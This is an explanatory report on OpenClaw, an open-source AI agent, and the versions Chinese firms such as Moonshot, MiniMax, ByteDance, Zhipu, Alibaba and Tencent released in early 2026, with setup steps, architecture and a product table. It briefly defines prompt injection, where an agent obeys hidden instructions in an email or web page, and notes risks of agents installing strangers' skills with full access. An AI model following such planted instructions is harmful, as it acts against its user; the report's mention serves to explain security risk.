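# The OpenClaw products Chinese technology firms released after Spring Festival 2026

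## What is OpenClaw, and why was it hard to install?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent. It uses a language model to answer questions and to choose and carry out actions, such as sending email or editing files. In the weeks after the Lunar New Year of 17 February 2026, and most visibly between 6 and 10 March, Chinese technology firms including Zhipu AI, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent released their own versions. Many of these products took over work that the original left to its users.

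### From Warelay to OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay, short for WhatsApp Relay. It did little more than send and answer WhatsApp messages from a command line. The project then became CLAWDIS, Clawdbot, Moltbot and finally OpenClaw, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who traced the names through its Git history, the log of every change to its files.

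"Clawd" was a pun on Claude, the family of models from the US company Anthropic, and Anthropic's lawyers asked for a different name. According to OpenClaw's history page, the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on 30 January. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that Moltbot, a reference to how lobsters shed their shells, "never quite rolled off the tongue". The lobster remained the mascot, which is why Chinese users call installing and training an agent "raising a lobster".

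By then the project was already famous among programmers. Users of GitHub, the site that hosts its code, can give it a star, which is roughly a bookmark. It had 117,532 stars on 30 January, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and 247,000 by 2 March.

Steinberger released the code under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use. Anyone may copy or change the software and sell products built with it, without paying or asking permission, so Chinese firms did not need a deal with Steinberger before shipping their own versions. The only real condition is that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Companies that alter the code do not have to publish their changes. The licence provides no warranty and grants no explicit right to the project's name or logo.

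On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and wrote that OpenClaw would "move to a foundation and stay open and independent". Some press reports wrongly said that OpenAI had acquired OpenClaw. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quoted a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that a foundation would hold the project and OpenAI would continue to support it. Willison (2026) also reported that a new independent foundation would take ownership. OpenAI sponsors the project and, according to Steinberger, promised him time to work on it. By August 2026 the front page of OpenClaw's code repository listed the OpenClaw Foundation, a non-profit, as the developer.

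### How a message becomes an action

The central part of OpenClaw is the gateway, a process that stays running and links the chat apps, the model and the tools. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each machine runs a single gateway, which holds all the chat connections. The language model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic, and OpenClaw sends it text over the internet.

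Suppose a user messages OpenClaw from her phone, asking it to sort this morning's email and tell her what needs an answer today. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar request through the software, and OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives the same order of events.

The gateway receives the message and checks that the sender is authorized. The software then gathers standing instructions, the recent conversation, notes from earlier sessions, a list of available tools and short descriptions of the installed skills. It adds the user's message and sends everything to the model.

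The model only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. OpenClaw checks the text for a request in a fixed format that names a tool and the details the tool needs. The first request might be for an email tool to fetch everything unread since midnight. OpenClaw runs the tool, adds the result, such as forty senders and subject lines, to the end of the text, and sends all of it to the model again. The second request might be to open one message with a vague subject line, and the third to move the newsletters into a folder. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete or the software reaches its limit on the number of rounds. The gateway then delivers the final answer to the user's chat app, and OpenClaw saves the exchange.

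Pirch and colleagues write this loop out as a short algorithm. The list of messages starts with two entries, the standing instructions and the user's request. Every tool call adds two more, the model's output and the tool's result. After ten tool calls the list holds 22 entries, and the model has to read all of them to produce the next step. An errand like this one therefore uses far more tokens, the small units of text in which models read and write, than a question to a chatbot, and model companies bill by the token.

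A timer, like a message, can start the loop, so the same user could have her inbox sorted at seven every morning without asking. In the May 2026 version, a single run could last up to 48 hours by default.

#### Tools and skills

Tools are programs that each do one thing, such as read a file, run a command on the computer or search the web. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that tells the agent how to use its tools for one kind of task. An inbox skill, for example, might tell the agent to file invoices separately and to draft replies without sending them. OpenClaw's *Skills* specifies that the folder contains a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a few labelled lines about the skill and continues with the instructions. If a skill in the user's workspace has the same name as one that came with the software, OpenClaw uses the one in the workspace.

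Pirch and colleagues warn against mistaking a skill for a script. The model reads the skill's instructions, and its output determines which tools run; the software doesn't execute the instructions line by line. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions if the model or the preceding conversation changes. An instruction never to send a reply is a strong hint to the model, but it doesn't guarantee that no reply will be sent.

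Users can write skills themselves or download them from ClawHub, the project's public library. When ClawHub is switched on, the agent can also find and download new skills there as it needs them. This is convenient but risky, because strangers write many of the skills.

#### Memory and the choice of model

A language model retains nothing between calls, so OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files on the user's disk and sends parts of them to the model with each new request. The first files are created during a setup conversation called "hatching", in which the agent asks the user what to call itself and how to address her. The Chinese handbook *一人公司超级助手 用OpenClaw打造全自动AI军团* ("Super assistant for the one-person company ...") describes one file for the agent's character (SOUL.md), one for the person it serves (USER.md), one for lasting facts (MEMORY.md) and dated files for daily notes. The user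 can open and correct any of them in a text editor.

The handbook's claim that all data stay on the user's own computer is true only if the model also runs there. With a hosted model, every round of the loop sends the relevant emails and notes to the company that runs the model.

OpenClaw works with many models, so the user chooses which company supplies the model. In early February, OpenClaw recommended Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on its repository's front page, partly for its better resistance to prompt injection, in which an agent follows hidden instructions in an email or web page as if they came from its user. The 30 January release had added support for two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 from the start-up Moonshot AI and MiMo-V2-Flash from the phone maker Xiaomi.

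### What a user had to do in early 2026

The software cost nothing, but it came as a kit. Moltbot's *Getting Started*, the official guide from the few days when the project had that name, gives most of the steps:

1. Install Node.js, the program that runs OpenClaw's code, in version 22 or later. Windows users first had to install WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, because the developers had not tested the software on Windows itself.
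2. Open a terminal, paste in an installation command, and then start a setup wizard with a second command.
3. Give the wizard access to a model. This usually meant an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a paid online service, and so an account with a model company. Some existing subscriptions would also do. Without one or the other the agent could not reply at all. Web search worked best with another key, from the search company Brave.
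4. Connect a chat app. For WhatsApp the user scanned a QR code with her phone. For Telegram she created a bot account and copied its access code into the settings. Her first message to the bot brought back only a pairing code, and the bot ignored her until she returned to the terminal and approved it.
5. Decide what the agent could touch. By default its tools ran directly on the computer, with full access, whenever the owner was the one talking to it. Fencing off other conversations took a change to a configuration file.
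6. Leave the machine on. The wizard could set the gateway to run in the background, but a laptop that goes to sleep takes the agent with it. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* recommends a laptop for testing only, and a small rented server or an old desktop for constant use.

Installing OpenClaw would give an experienced programmer little trouble. Guides differ on how hard it was for other people, sometimes within a single page. Codecademy's *Open Claw Tutorial Installation to First Chat Setup* presents the agent as accessible to non-developers, but assumes the reader is comfortable in the terminal and already has Node.js. It also warns that some screenshots and file paths may still show the project's earlier names, which is a real obstacle for someone copying commands they do not understand. The Chinese handbook is more realistic. Its study plan allows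 beginners one to two weeks to set up the software and run a few basic tasks, and its list of useful skills includes resolving conflicts between software packages and opening ports on a cloud server.

One OpenClaw maintainer, known as Shadow, warned on Discord that the software was too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line. Steinberger said he joined OpenAI because he wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use". In February Kris Marszalek, the founder of AI.com, advertised his site as a secure OpenClaw that needed no technical skills, though Willison found that visitors could only reserve a username at that point. Setting up OpenClaw itself was still much harder in March than in November 2026, when, according to its *Getting started* guide, one command would produce a working chat in about five minutes.

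### Why it was harder in China

Two of the six steps were harder for users in mainland China. The first was getting access to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there, so users could not get the model the project recommended by ordinary means. This was more an inconvenience than a barrier, since OpenClaw already supported Kimi and MiMo by the end of January.

The chat app was the bigger problem. WhatsApp and Telegram, the two apps that most guides began with, do not work on the mainland without software to bypass the state's internet filter. In early February, the project listed more than a dozen supported apps, including Zalo, which is popular in Vietnam, but no Chinese ones. iMessage works in China, but connecting it required a Mac. Users could still talk to the agent through a browser page on the computer where it was running, but they lost much of the appeal, which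 was being able to send an errand from a phone and find it done.

The apps that people in China use instead come mostly from three companies:

- WeChat, from Tencent, is the country's main messaging app and also handles payments.
- QQ is Tencent's older messaging service.
- WeCom is Tencent's workplace counterpart to WeChat.
- Feishu, from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, combines workplace chat with documents and calendars; the version for other countries is called Lark.
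- DingTalk is Alibaba's workplace chat app.

Outside developers could write the missing connections because OpenClaw accepts add-ons for new chat apps, and the Chinese handbook treats all five as ordinary ways to reach an agent. But users then had to install the add-on as well. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had an advantage over volunteers because each owned a chat app, sold access to language models and rented out servers. Each could therefore supply the connection, the API key and the always-on machine in a single product.

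## Which firms released a version, and when did they start?

*Zhipu, ByteDance, Other Chinese Internet Giants Launch OpenClaw Versions*, Zhang's report of 10 March 2026 for the business news outlet Yicai, names thirteen Chinese firms. It describes products from six of them: the language model developer Zhipu AI, ByteDance, the search company Baidu, Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent. It lists the other seven without giving products or dates: the online retailer JD.com, Huawei, the delivery company Meituan, NetEase's subsidiary Youdao, the model developers Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and the security company 360.

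By 10 March, four firms had launched versions that ran OpenClaw's own code, and Tencent was testing one. A count of thirteen firms is too high if only such versions qualify, but too low if all related products count. Several of the thirteen had started well before the Lunar New Year.

Two days after Zhang's report, an article on an investment-promotion website, *With many regions rushing to get into the "lobster farming" business* (2026), put the number at "at least 13". This is weak confirmation because the article cites "incomplete statistics" and names products from only six firms, all on Zhang's list. It also counts "related solutions" in cloud services, social media, payments and hardware.

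If related solutions count, several more organisations belong on the list:

- Kingsoft Cloud was offering servers with the software already installed on 28 January.
- China's state-backed supercomputing network connected OpenClaw services to Feishu and WeCom on 9 March, as Cheng (2026), in *'AI lobster' propels launch of localized Chinese products*, reported.
- The phone maker Honor announced a platform called Lobster Universe on 10 March.
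- SenseTime, an older AI company, said on 12 March that it had linked its office assistant to OpenClaw, according to Gordon (2026), in *'Raise a lobster'*.

### What counts as a version

Press reports used "version" for four kinds of product:

- A hosted version is a copy of OpenClaw on a company's servers, which the user reaches through a browser or an app. Examples are Moonshot's Kimi Claw, MiniMax's MaxClaw, ByteDance's ArkClaw and Baidu's DuClaw.
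- A local version is a repackaged copy of OpenClaw that runs on the user's own computer, such as Zhipu's AutoClaw or Tencent's QClaw.
- A compatible agent is a firm's own software, which can use OpenClaw skills but is not a copy of OpenClaw. Tencent's WorkBuddy is the clearest case.
- A phone agent is part of a phone's operating system and comes from the phone's maker. Xiaomi's miclaw and Huawei's Xiaoyi Claw are phone agents.

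Copies of OpenClaw and agents that are only compatible with it can run the same skills, so they are easy to confuse from outside. TMTPost's *China's OpenClaw Craze Amid Tencent's Launch of Related Products* reported, citing what it called official sources, that Tencent had developed WorkBuddy's core itself and had not based it on OpenClaw. TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, also described WorkBuddy as compatible with OpenClaw skills. Yet WorkBuddy appears in nearly every list of Chinese OpenClaw versions. Tencent's QClaw does contain OpenClaw, so it meets the strict definition, but it was still in testing on 10 March.

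Alibaba's CoPaw is harder to classify. GMT8 Press' *Alibaba Cloud announces the release of CoPaw* (2026) presents it as a personal assistant that continues OpenClaw's approach but is simpler to install. In *China is Devouring OpenClaw Raw*, the newsletter writer weijinresearch calls it Alibaba's "counterpart" to the other firms' products. Neither calls it a copy. "Compatible agent" is the closest label, though it's unclear whether CoPaw could run OpenClaw skills when Alibaba announced it.

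The phone agents are less closely related to OpenClaw. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, called miclaw a "mobile lobster", but reports describe it as a Xiaomi system and don't indicate that it contains OpenClaw's code. It works at the level of the phone's operating system and runs on Xiaomi's own language model. The choice of model is weak evidence that miclaw is a separate system, since OpenClaw can use many models.

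### How many are left on a strict definition

Xiaomi, Huawei, Youdao and Meituan do not count if a version must run OpenClaw's code and the firm must supply more than a server to run it on. Xiaomi and Huawei made phone agents, Youdao's product, LobsterAI, appears to be Youdao's own agent, and Meituan has no identifiable product.

Baidu, JD and Alibaba are excluded as of 10 March for a different reason. Their known offerings by then were mostly the original software on a rented server. Zhang describes Baidu's offer as a four-step visual deployment process and Alibaba's as one-click deployment alongside AgentBay, its platform for running agents.

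NamiClaw, from the security company 360, is a desktop client with more than 13,000 ready-made skills, according to Nero. It is unclear when 360 released it or how it relates to OpenClaw's code.

That leaves Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and ByteDance, plus Tencent if a test counts as a release. Baidu joined them a day later with DuClaw. Alibaba Cloud launched JVS Claw, a phone app for setting up and using OpenClaw, before 20 March, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026). JD had a hosted version by 24 March, when it described its AI work in an account summarised by GMT8 Press (2026). The strict count by late March was therefore eight including Tencent, or nine if NamiClaw runs OpenClaw.

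The table lists the main products by date. "Open" means the firm had launched the product and reports mention no invitation or waiting list, though users may have had to pay.

| Firm | Product | Kind | Date in 2026 | Status at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetEase Youdao | LobsterAI | Compatible agent | 11 February | Open; "official" launch reported on 11 March |
| Alibaba | CoPaw | Probably a compatible agent | 14 February | Announced |
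| Moonshot AI | Kimi Claw | Hosted version | 15 February | Announced as running on kimi.com |
| MiniMax | MaxClaw | Hosted version | 26 February | Open |
| Xiaomi | miclaw | Phone agent | 6 March | Closed test |
| Tencent | WorkBuddy | Compatible agent | 9 March | Open, as a public test |
| ByteDance | ArkClaw | Hosted version | 9 March | Open |
| Tencent | QClaw | Local version | By 10 March | In testing |
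| Zhipu AI | AutoClaw | Local version | 10 March | Launched; beta for selected users |
| Honor | Lobster Universe | Phone agent, also for PCs and tablets | 10 March | Announced |
| Huawei | Xiaoyi Claw | Phone agent | 11 March | Closed internal test |
| Baidu | DuClaw | Hosted version | 11 March | Open |
| Alibaba | JVS Claw | Hosted version | March, before the 20th | Open |
| JD.com | OpenClaw cloud service | Hosted version | By 24 March | Open |

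Zhipu also made a hosted version, AutoGLM-OpenClaw, with Alibaba's AgentBay. TechNode mentions it in the same article as WorkBuddy, so it was probably available by about the second week of March, but the exact release date is uncertain.

Some dates in the table are firmer than others. The Kimi Claw date is reliable because *Moonshot AI launches Kimi Claw browser-based AI agent platform* (Çıtak, 2026) reproduces Moonshot's own post of 15 February. The two sources for MaxClaw give dates a day apart. *Minimax launches MaxClaw* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reported a company announcement on 26 February, and MiniMax (2026) issued an English press release from San Francisco on 27 February. The earlier date is better for the launch in China.

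Sources give two release dates for Youdao's LobsterAI. Clawverse's *LobsterAI*, an entry in an online directory of agents, gives 11 February, while iTiger's *Youdao Launches LobsterAI*, a stock-news item of 11 March, reports that Youdao "officially" launched it that day. According to the March item, LobsterAI "now" has a skill store, which suggests that an earlier edition was already available. Both dates may therefore be right, but the directory entry is the only source for the February date.

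AutoClaw's status is also a little unclear. Zhang writes that Zhipu launched it on 10 March. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches AutoClaw for one-click local AI deployment to rival tech giants* (2026) adds that a beta was open to selected users and an official release would follow. However, this could refer to either AutoClaw or Pony-Alpha-2, the language model Zhipu supplied with it.

Zhipu advertised AutoClaw as China's first "one-click install" local version of OpenClaw. If Clawverse's date is right, Youdao had offered LobsterAI, an agent with a double-click installer, a month earlier. Zhipu's claim can still be true, but only because LobsterAI was not a copy of OpenClaw.

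### What the cloud companies sold in January

The table omits the earliest Chinese offers because they rented out computers with OpenClaw on them. Tencent Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, the country's two largest cloud providers, launched one-click deployment on 28 January, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). That was the day after the project was renamed Moltbot and almost three weeks before the Lunar New Year.

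Yicai (2026) reported on 29 January that the cloud units of Baidu and JD had also released versions. The next day, KrASIA's *JD Cloud offers Moltbot image* described JD's version as a prebuilt image (a copy of a server's disk with the software already installed) that customers could start in three steps.

Kingsoft Cloud's *在云服务器上部署Moltbot* (2026) ("Deploying Moltbot on a cloud server"), last updated on the evening of 28 January, illustrates what such a customer bought. Kingsoft recommended a machine with at least two virtual processors, 4 GB of memory and a 50 GB disk, and supplied an Ubuntu Linux image with Moltbot installed. The customer still needed an API key from a model company. Kingsoft gave Telegram, WhatsApp, Slack and Discord as examples of chat apps, and advised renting a server outside mainland China, such as in Singapore, to reduce delays.

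With the image, customers didn't have to install OpenClaw or keep a machine of their own running, but they still had to arrange access to a model and connect a chat app. The suggested apps were of little use to most people in China. JD's image also required an API key and a guided setup. Alibaba Cloud customers chose the size of their server and could change it later, as Justin See explained on the company's website. This suited people who already knew how to run a server.

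Six weeks later, Baidu's DuClaw removed most of these choices. Users did not have to rent a server, pick an image or enter an API key, and they could switch between several Chinese models in the browser, according to TechNode's *Baidu launches zero deployment OpenClaw service DuClaw* (2026). This simpler setup makes DuClaw a product in a way the January images were not, although both run OpenClaw on a cloud company's machine. Baidu planned to add connections to the main messaging apps later.

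Baidu also made the change gradually. It was offering Moltbot services on 29 January, according to Yicai. TMTPost's *Baidu Cloud Launches OpenClaw's Simplified Deployment Solution in China* (2026) reports that on 9 February Baidu launched an "Express Simplified Edition", which let developers set up OpenClaw on a server through a visual control panel. This looks like the four-step process that Zhang counted as Baidu's version a month later. DuClaw followed on 11 March.

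In late March, JD described its one-click servers, all-in-one machines and hosted service together as products it had developed with OpenClaw and its own JoyAI models, without separating hosting from products. Either 30 January or March can be defended as JD's start date, depending on what counts as a release.

### Did development begin after the holiday?

Several of the firms began work before the Lunar New Year on 17 February, although the best-known releases came in March.

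Tencent, Alibaba, JD and Kingsoft had all adapted their cloud services by the end of January, and Baidu had done so by 9 February at the latest. This was mostly packaging and arguably not development, but firms were also developing products before the New Year on 17 February. Moonshot announced Kimi Claw two days before the New Year, with 40 GB of storage per user and access to more than 5,000 skills from ClawHub. Alibaba's Tongyi team had announced CoPaw a day earlier, and Youdao's LobsterAI was probably out by 11 February. Work on all three must have started before these dates.

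The firms have disclosed little about when they began. Moonshot's case is the best documented. LongPort's *The big companies' Claw have brought "Lobster Equality"* reports, citing sources close to the company, that Kimi Claw was not the result of long-term planning. The dates are consistent with this. OpenClaw became famous in late January, when Moonshot also released K2.5, the model on which Kimi Claw first ran, and Kimi Claw came out about two weeks later. So Moonshot developed it hurriedly, but before the holiday.

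According to a timeline on Caixin's website, Tencent spent "weeks" in the period up to January working on the one-click template and on connections to QQ and WeCom. If so, its engineers had begun by early January, before most people outside programming had heard of the OpenClaw project. I would not rely on this account, because the timeline is AI-generated and may have merged the January template with chat connections that came later.

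The claim could still be true of other products. MaxClaw appeared nine days after the New Year, and ArkClaw, AutoClaw and DuClaw about three weeks after it. Three weeks is enough to add a simpler interface to a free program, since Moonshot seems to have needed about two. AutoClaw may have taken longer because Zhipu supplied it with a model tuned for OpenClaw, but the launch reports don't say when that work started.

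WorkBuddy and the phone agents raise a different problem, because their makers used their own software, some of which may be older than the craze. A firm could have added support for OpenClaw skills, or just a lobster-themed name, to a product it was already developing, so there may be no clear date when work on the OpenClaw version began. Phone agents as a category predate the craze. In December 2025, ByteDance and the handset maker Nubia launched a phone whose AI could compare prices and book restaurants, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi, Huawei Rush to Deploy AI Agents Amid OpenClaw Craze* (2026).

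Chinese cloud companies were all already offering OpenClaw deployment guides during the Spring Festival holiday, according to weijinresearch. Releases became more frequent after the holiday, and most of the products aimed at people without technical skills date from then.

### From 6 to 10 March

The busiest period of releases began on Friday 6 March, when Xiaomi opened a limited test of miclaw. The agent had more than 50 functions, such as reading and sending messages, managing a calendar and opening files. Xiaomi warned that miclaw was still experimental and meant for enthusiasts.

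On the same day, Tencent Cloud engineers set up a booth outside the company's Shenzhen headquarters and installed the original OpenClaw software for free. Nearly 1,000 people came. Reports often mention this event alongside the product launches. Caixin says the engineers installed the software on cloud servers, while TMTPost says they installed it on visitors' own computers.

On Monday 9 March, Tencent released WorkBuddy, an office assistant that it said users could connect to WeCom in about a minute. ByteDance's cloud unit, Volcano Engine, launched ArkClaw the same day. ArkClaw ran in a browser and worked closely with Lark, the international version of Feishu. The supercomputing network also made its announcement that day.

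Zhipu launched AutoClaw for Windows and macOS on Tuesday 10 March, with more than 50 preinstalled skills. Honor announced Lobster Universe the same day. Zhang also reported that Tuesday that Tencent was testing QClaw, which could connect OpenClaw directly to WeChat and QQ. The test may have begun earlier. Caixin credits QClaw to the team behind Tencent's PC Manager, a maintenance and security program for Windows, and says only that it launched in March.

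Of the thirteen firms on Zhang's list, only Xiaomi, Tencent, ByteDance and Zhipu are known to have released or tested a new product in those five days. Moonshot, MiniMax and probably Youdao had done so earlier. Huawei followed a day later, on 11 March, when He Gang, the head of its consumer business, introduced Xiaoyi Claw, which was still in limited internal testing. Zhang had listed Huawei among the firms with a launched version on 10 March, so the report either referred to another Huawei product or was slightly premature.

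According to headlines on the OpenClaw news page of the Chinese outlet DoNews, on 22 March Baidu followed DuClaw with DuMate, a local product for businesses, and on 2 April Tencent Cloud released ClawPro, a platform for companies to set up and manage agents for their staff.

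## How did the versions that run on company servers work?

A hosted copy of OpenClaw runs the same loop as a copy on a laptop, but the gateway, memory files and tools are on a machine in a company's data centre. The user reaches them through a browser, an app or a chat window.

Chinese firms sold hosting in two forms. Cloud providers rented out servers with OpenClaw already installed, and customers configured the rest themselves. With finished services, the firm set up the server and usually supplied the model too, so the user had to do little more than click a button.

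### Renting a server with OpenClaw installed

Tencent Cloud sold OpenClaw on Lighthouse, its line of small servers for people who know little about cloud computing. According to Tencent Cloud's *Mastering OpenClaw*, the customer picks OpenClaw from a menu of ready-made applications, then chooses a region and a server size. Tencent recommends two processor cores and 4 GB of memory, though 2 GB is enough for simple uses. The region affects which services the agent can reach, so a server in mainland China suits QQ and Chinese models, while an overseas server suits Discord.

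Lighthouse's control panel replaces much of the command line. Customers paste in an API key for one of several Chinese model families, including Tencent's Hunyuan, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao. They can also add OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini as custom models, so they have almost as much choice of model as in the original software. The panel connects QQ, WeCom, DingTalk and Lark. Telegram, Discord and WhatsApp still require the command line, although OpenClaw's own early guides gave them priority over the Chinese apps.

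Tencent Cloud's *Deploy the OpenClaw Assistant on the cloud in seconds* exaggerates when it advertises the setup as "Zero-config for beginners." Installation takes one click, but the customer still has to get an API key from a model company and separate credentials for each chat app.

Alibaba Cloud simplified model setup for customers who used its own Qwen models, which were the default on its rented servers. The February version of Alibaba Cloud's *Quickly deploy and use OpenClaw* lists one Qwen model for text and another for images. Customers paid either by the token or through a Coding Plan, a subscription with a quota of model use. Once a subscriber exceeds the quota, further calls return an error and are not charged. This prevents surprise bills, but it could also stop an agent halfway through a task.

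Switching to another company's subscription was harder because customers had to log in to the server's terminal and edit OpenClaw's configuration file. Alibaba Cloud's *Integrating third-party models with OpenClaw* explains how to do this for plans from MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and others.

Users can easily make mistakes when editing an agent's settings files. ByteDance's cloud unit, Volcano Engine (also written Volcengine), has one web address for subscribers and another for customers who pay by use, and the two differ only by the word "coding". If a subscriber's agent has the wrong address, the subscriber is charged extra and the subscription goes unused, according to Volcengine's *OpenClaw 接入火山 CodingPlan 实践指南* ("Practical guide to connecting OpenClaw to the Volcano Coding Plan"). The address also appears in a second file, which many users forgot to change. On Alibaba's servers, a similar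 mistake could trigger a message that the user had reached a rate limit, according to Alibaba Cloud's *OpenClaw FAQ*.

OpenClaw could be slow even when configured correctly. Zhipu AI lets subscribers to its Coding Plan use OpenClaw but gives programming tools priority, so requests from OpenClaw wait in a queue or slow down when the company's servers are busy.

Baidu and JD sold similar packages. Zhang reported that Baidu added two of its own services to its four-step process, an AI search tool and a research agent called Qianfan, which customers could use as skills. Fortune (2026) lists JD among China's biggest cloud providers that embraced OpenClaw or a spinoff of it.

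### One set-up, from account to first message

Alibaba also offered OpenClaw on Wuying Workspace, which rents out a complete desktop computer in the cloud. The customer sees this desktop in a window on her own computer or phone. Alibaba Cloud's *Deploy OpenClaw (Clawdbot) on Wuying Workspace* gives the whole procedure:

1. Register an Alibaba Cloud account under a real name.
2. Download the Wuying program for Windows, macOS, Android or iOS, and log in.
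3. Buy the OpenClaw package from the shop inside the program. It combines a month's subscription with 2,000 credits, which pay for 500 hours on a machine with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory.
4. Turn off automatic hibernation. By default the cloud desktop goes to sleep ten minutes after the customer disconnects, and a sleeping agent may not answer messages from a chat app.
5. Open the OpenClaw settings and choose a model, such as Qwen3.5 Plus. Create an API key on the website of Model Studio, Alibaba's model service, paste it into the settings and wait for OpenClaw to restart.
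6. Open the cloud desktop, double-click the OpenClaw icon and type a message.

At this point the agent works only inside the cloud desktop. To reach it from DingTalk, the customer has to register as a developer and create a small DingTalk app. She needs developer permissions in an organisation, or has to create her own organisation. She then adds a bot to the app, sets how the bot receives messages, publishes a version, and copies the client ID and client secret into the Wuying program. Alibaba's guide lists nine steps for this, more than for any other part of the set-up.

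Installing OpenClaw manually meant typing commands in a terminal, accepting a warning in the setup wizard that it is "powerful and inherently risky", and keeping a computer switched on. Alibaba's procedure removes the installation and the need for a spare computer. Users still have to supply an API key and connect a chat app, the two steps that gave users in China the most trouble. Beginners may also still need the terminal, because changing the cloud desktop's language to Chinese takes six typed commands.

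The package's 2,000 credits cover 500 hours, which an agent running day and night uses up in just under 21 days. Alibaba charges separately for the model's tokens unless the customer buys another subscription.

### Services that were ready to use

Moonshot's Kimi Claw sets up OpenClaw for the user. She logs in to Kimi's website and clicks "Create". About a minute later, she has a copy of OpenClaw connected to Moonshot's K2.5 Thinking model, according to Kimi (2026), Moonshot's own site. She doesn't need an API key because the agent uses the credit included in her membership. Kimi's *Deploy OpenClaw in the cloud*, a later help page, gives the setup time as a "few minutes" and lists the model as K2.6 Thinking.

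Moonshot added its own web search, which the agent can use to fetch live data from sites such as Yahoo Finance. It also made the skills on ClawHub available from the chat, where the user can describe a job and ask the agent to find, install and combine suitable ones. The model then chooses among thousands of skills written by strangers, and a beginner is unlikely to check its choice.

MiniMax's MaxClaw worked the same way. Users select MaxClaw on the MiniMax Agent site and click "Deploy Now", and MiniMax says the agent is running ten seconds later. The company added tools for making images and video, which would otherwise require accounts with other services. At launch it also supplied more than 10,000 "Experts", ready-made agents for work such as trend tracking and financial modelling, according to TestingCatalog's *MiniMax launches managed always-on MaxClaw AI Agent*.

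MiniMax's *AI Agents Reimagined for Non-Technical Users* lists a recommendation from Steinberger among its reviews of MaxClaw. But the quotation is about using MiniMax's model with his own software, at about 5% of the cost of Anthropic's, and doesn't mention MaxClaw.

ByteDance's ArkClaw gave users a choice of models. It also worked with OpenClaw's official add-on for Feishu, so the agent could handle calendars and documents without repeatedly asking for the same permissions. CnTechPost's *ByteDance joins OpenClaw race with launch of cloud-based ArkClaw* (2026) also describes a built-in security scan meant to prevent data leaks. According to Claw Times, ArkClaw's chief architect, Li Guodong, compared the product to cloud services for MySQL, a free database program that many companies pay a cloud provider to run.

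ArkClaw became more like a complete computer. Volcengine's later documentation covers a cloud disk, backups, security logs, automatic repairs and a cloud PC with its own browser. Users can also open the original OpenClaw console, connect from a terminal or move an existing copy of OpenClaw to ArkClaw.

Alibaba's Wuying team built JVS Claw on the same cloud desktops, but users controlled it from a phone. CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches JVS Claw mobile app to capture China's agentic AI market* (2026) describes it as an app for people who can't program and reports that it was still in closed testing in mid-March. CnTechPost's *Alibaba expands AI reach with public launch of JVS Claw* (2026) reports that by the public launch later that month, a subscription covered both a dedicated cloud computer and model calls, which users paid for separately in the Wuying procedure. Alibaba suggested using JVS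 Claw to market products online, check why a website ranked poorly in search results and follow world events.

Four of the services compare as follows.

| Service | Model | Chat apps | Price or free allowance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArkClaw | Doubao, Kimi, MiniMax or GLM, as the user chose | Feishu and several others | Free at launch with ByteDance's Coding Plan Pro | CnTechPost |
| Kimi Claw | Moonshot's K2.5 Thinking, later K2.6 Thinking | WeChat, Feishu, WeCom and others | Part of the Allegretto membership and higher plans | Kimi |
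| MaxClaw | MiniMax's M2.5, later M2.7 | Telegram, Discord and Slack | $19 a month | MiniMax |
| JVS Claw | Supplied with the subscription | Controlled from its own phone app | 8,000 credits for 14 days in the closed test; a seven-day trial after the public launch | CnTechPost |

Baidu had two products of this kind in March. Besides its browser service DuClaw, the company released an Android app for OpenClaw that could help users shop online and book travel, according to OODA Loop's *Alibaba Debuts OpenClaw App to Feed China's Agentic AI Addiction*.

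Zhipu's AutoGLM-OpenClaw is harder to classify. Zhipu built it from an OpenClaw image on Alibaba's AgentBay, and TechNode describes it as a way for companies to run agents without their own infrastructure. Zhipu therefore relied on a competitor's servers, since Alibaba also makes language models. The launch report doesn't give the product's price or list the chat apps and models it supports.

#### Why some services fixed the model

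Most of the finished services offered fewer models than OpenClaw supports. Moonshot and MiniMax each connected their own model automatically. ByteDance and Baidu offered several models, all Chinese. ArkClaw users could not select Claude, GPT or Gemini, according to Samer in *ByteDance Launches ArkClaw*. Samer was writing for a competing hosting company, but the claim fits the list of models ByteDance announced.

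Cost is one likely reason. TestingCatalog puts the price of a complex task at $0.15 with MiniMax's M2.5 and $3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At those rates, MaxClaw's monthly fee of $19 would pay for about 127 tasks on M2.5 but only six on Opus. A firm that charges a flat fee can't easily let its customers pick the expensive model. MiniMax and Moonshot also had an interest in getting people to use their own models.

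The limits were not always strict. Kimi Claw includes a web terminal, where a confident user could probably add another model by editing OpenClaw's configuration file, although someone who can do that has less need for Kimi Claw.

#### Chat apps and prices

The choice of chat apps depended on the market. MiniMax's English site lists only Telegram, Discord and Slack for MaxClaw, none of which is commonly used in China. Moonshot's main help page lists WeChat, Feishu, WeCom and the microblogging site Weibo, while Kimi's *Product overview*, for international users, lists Telegram. Kimi Claw therefore suited users of Chinese chat apps much better than MaxClaw did, at least going by MiniMax's English site.

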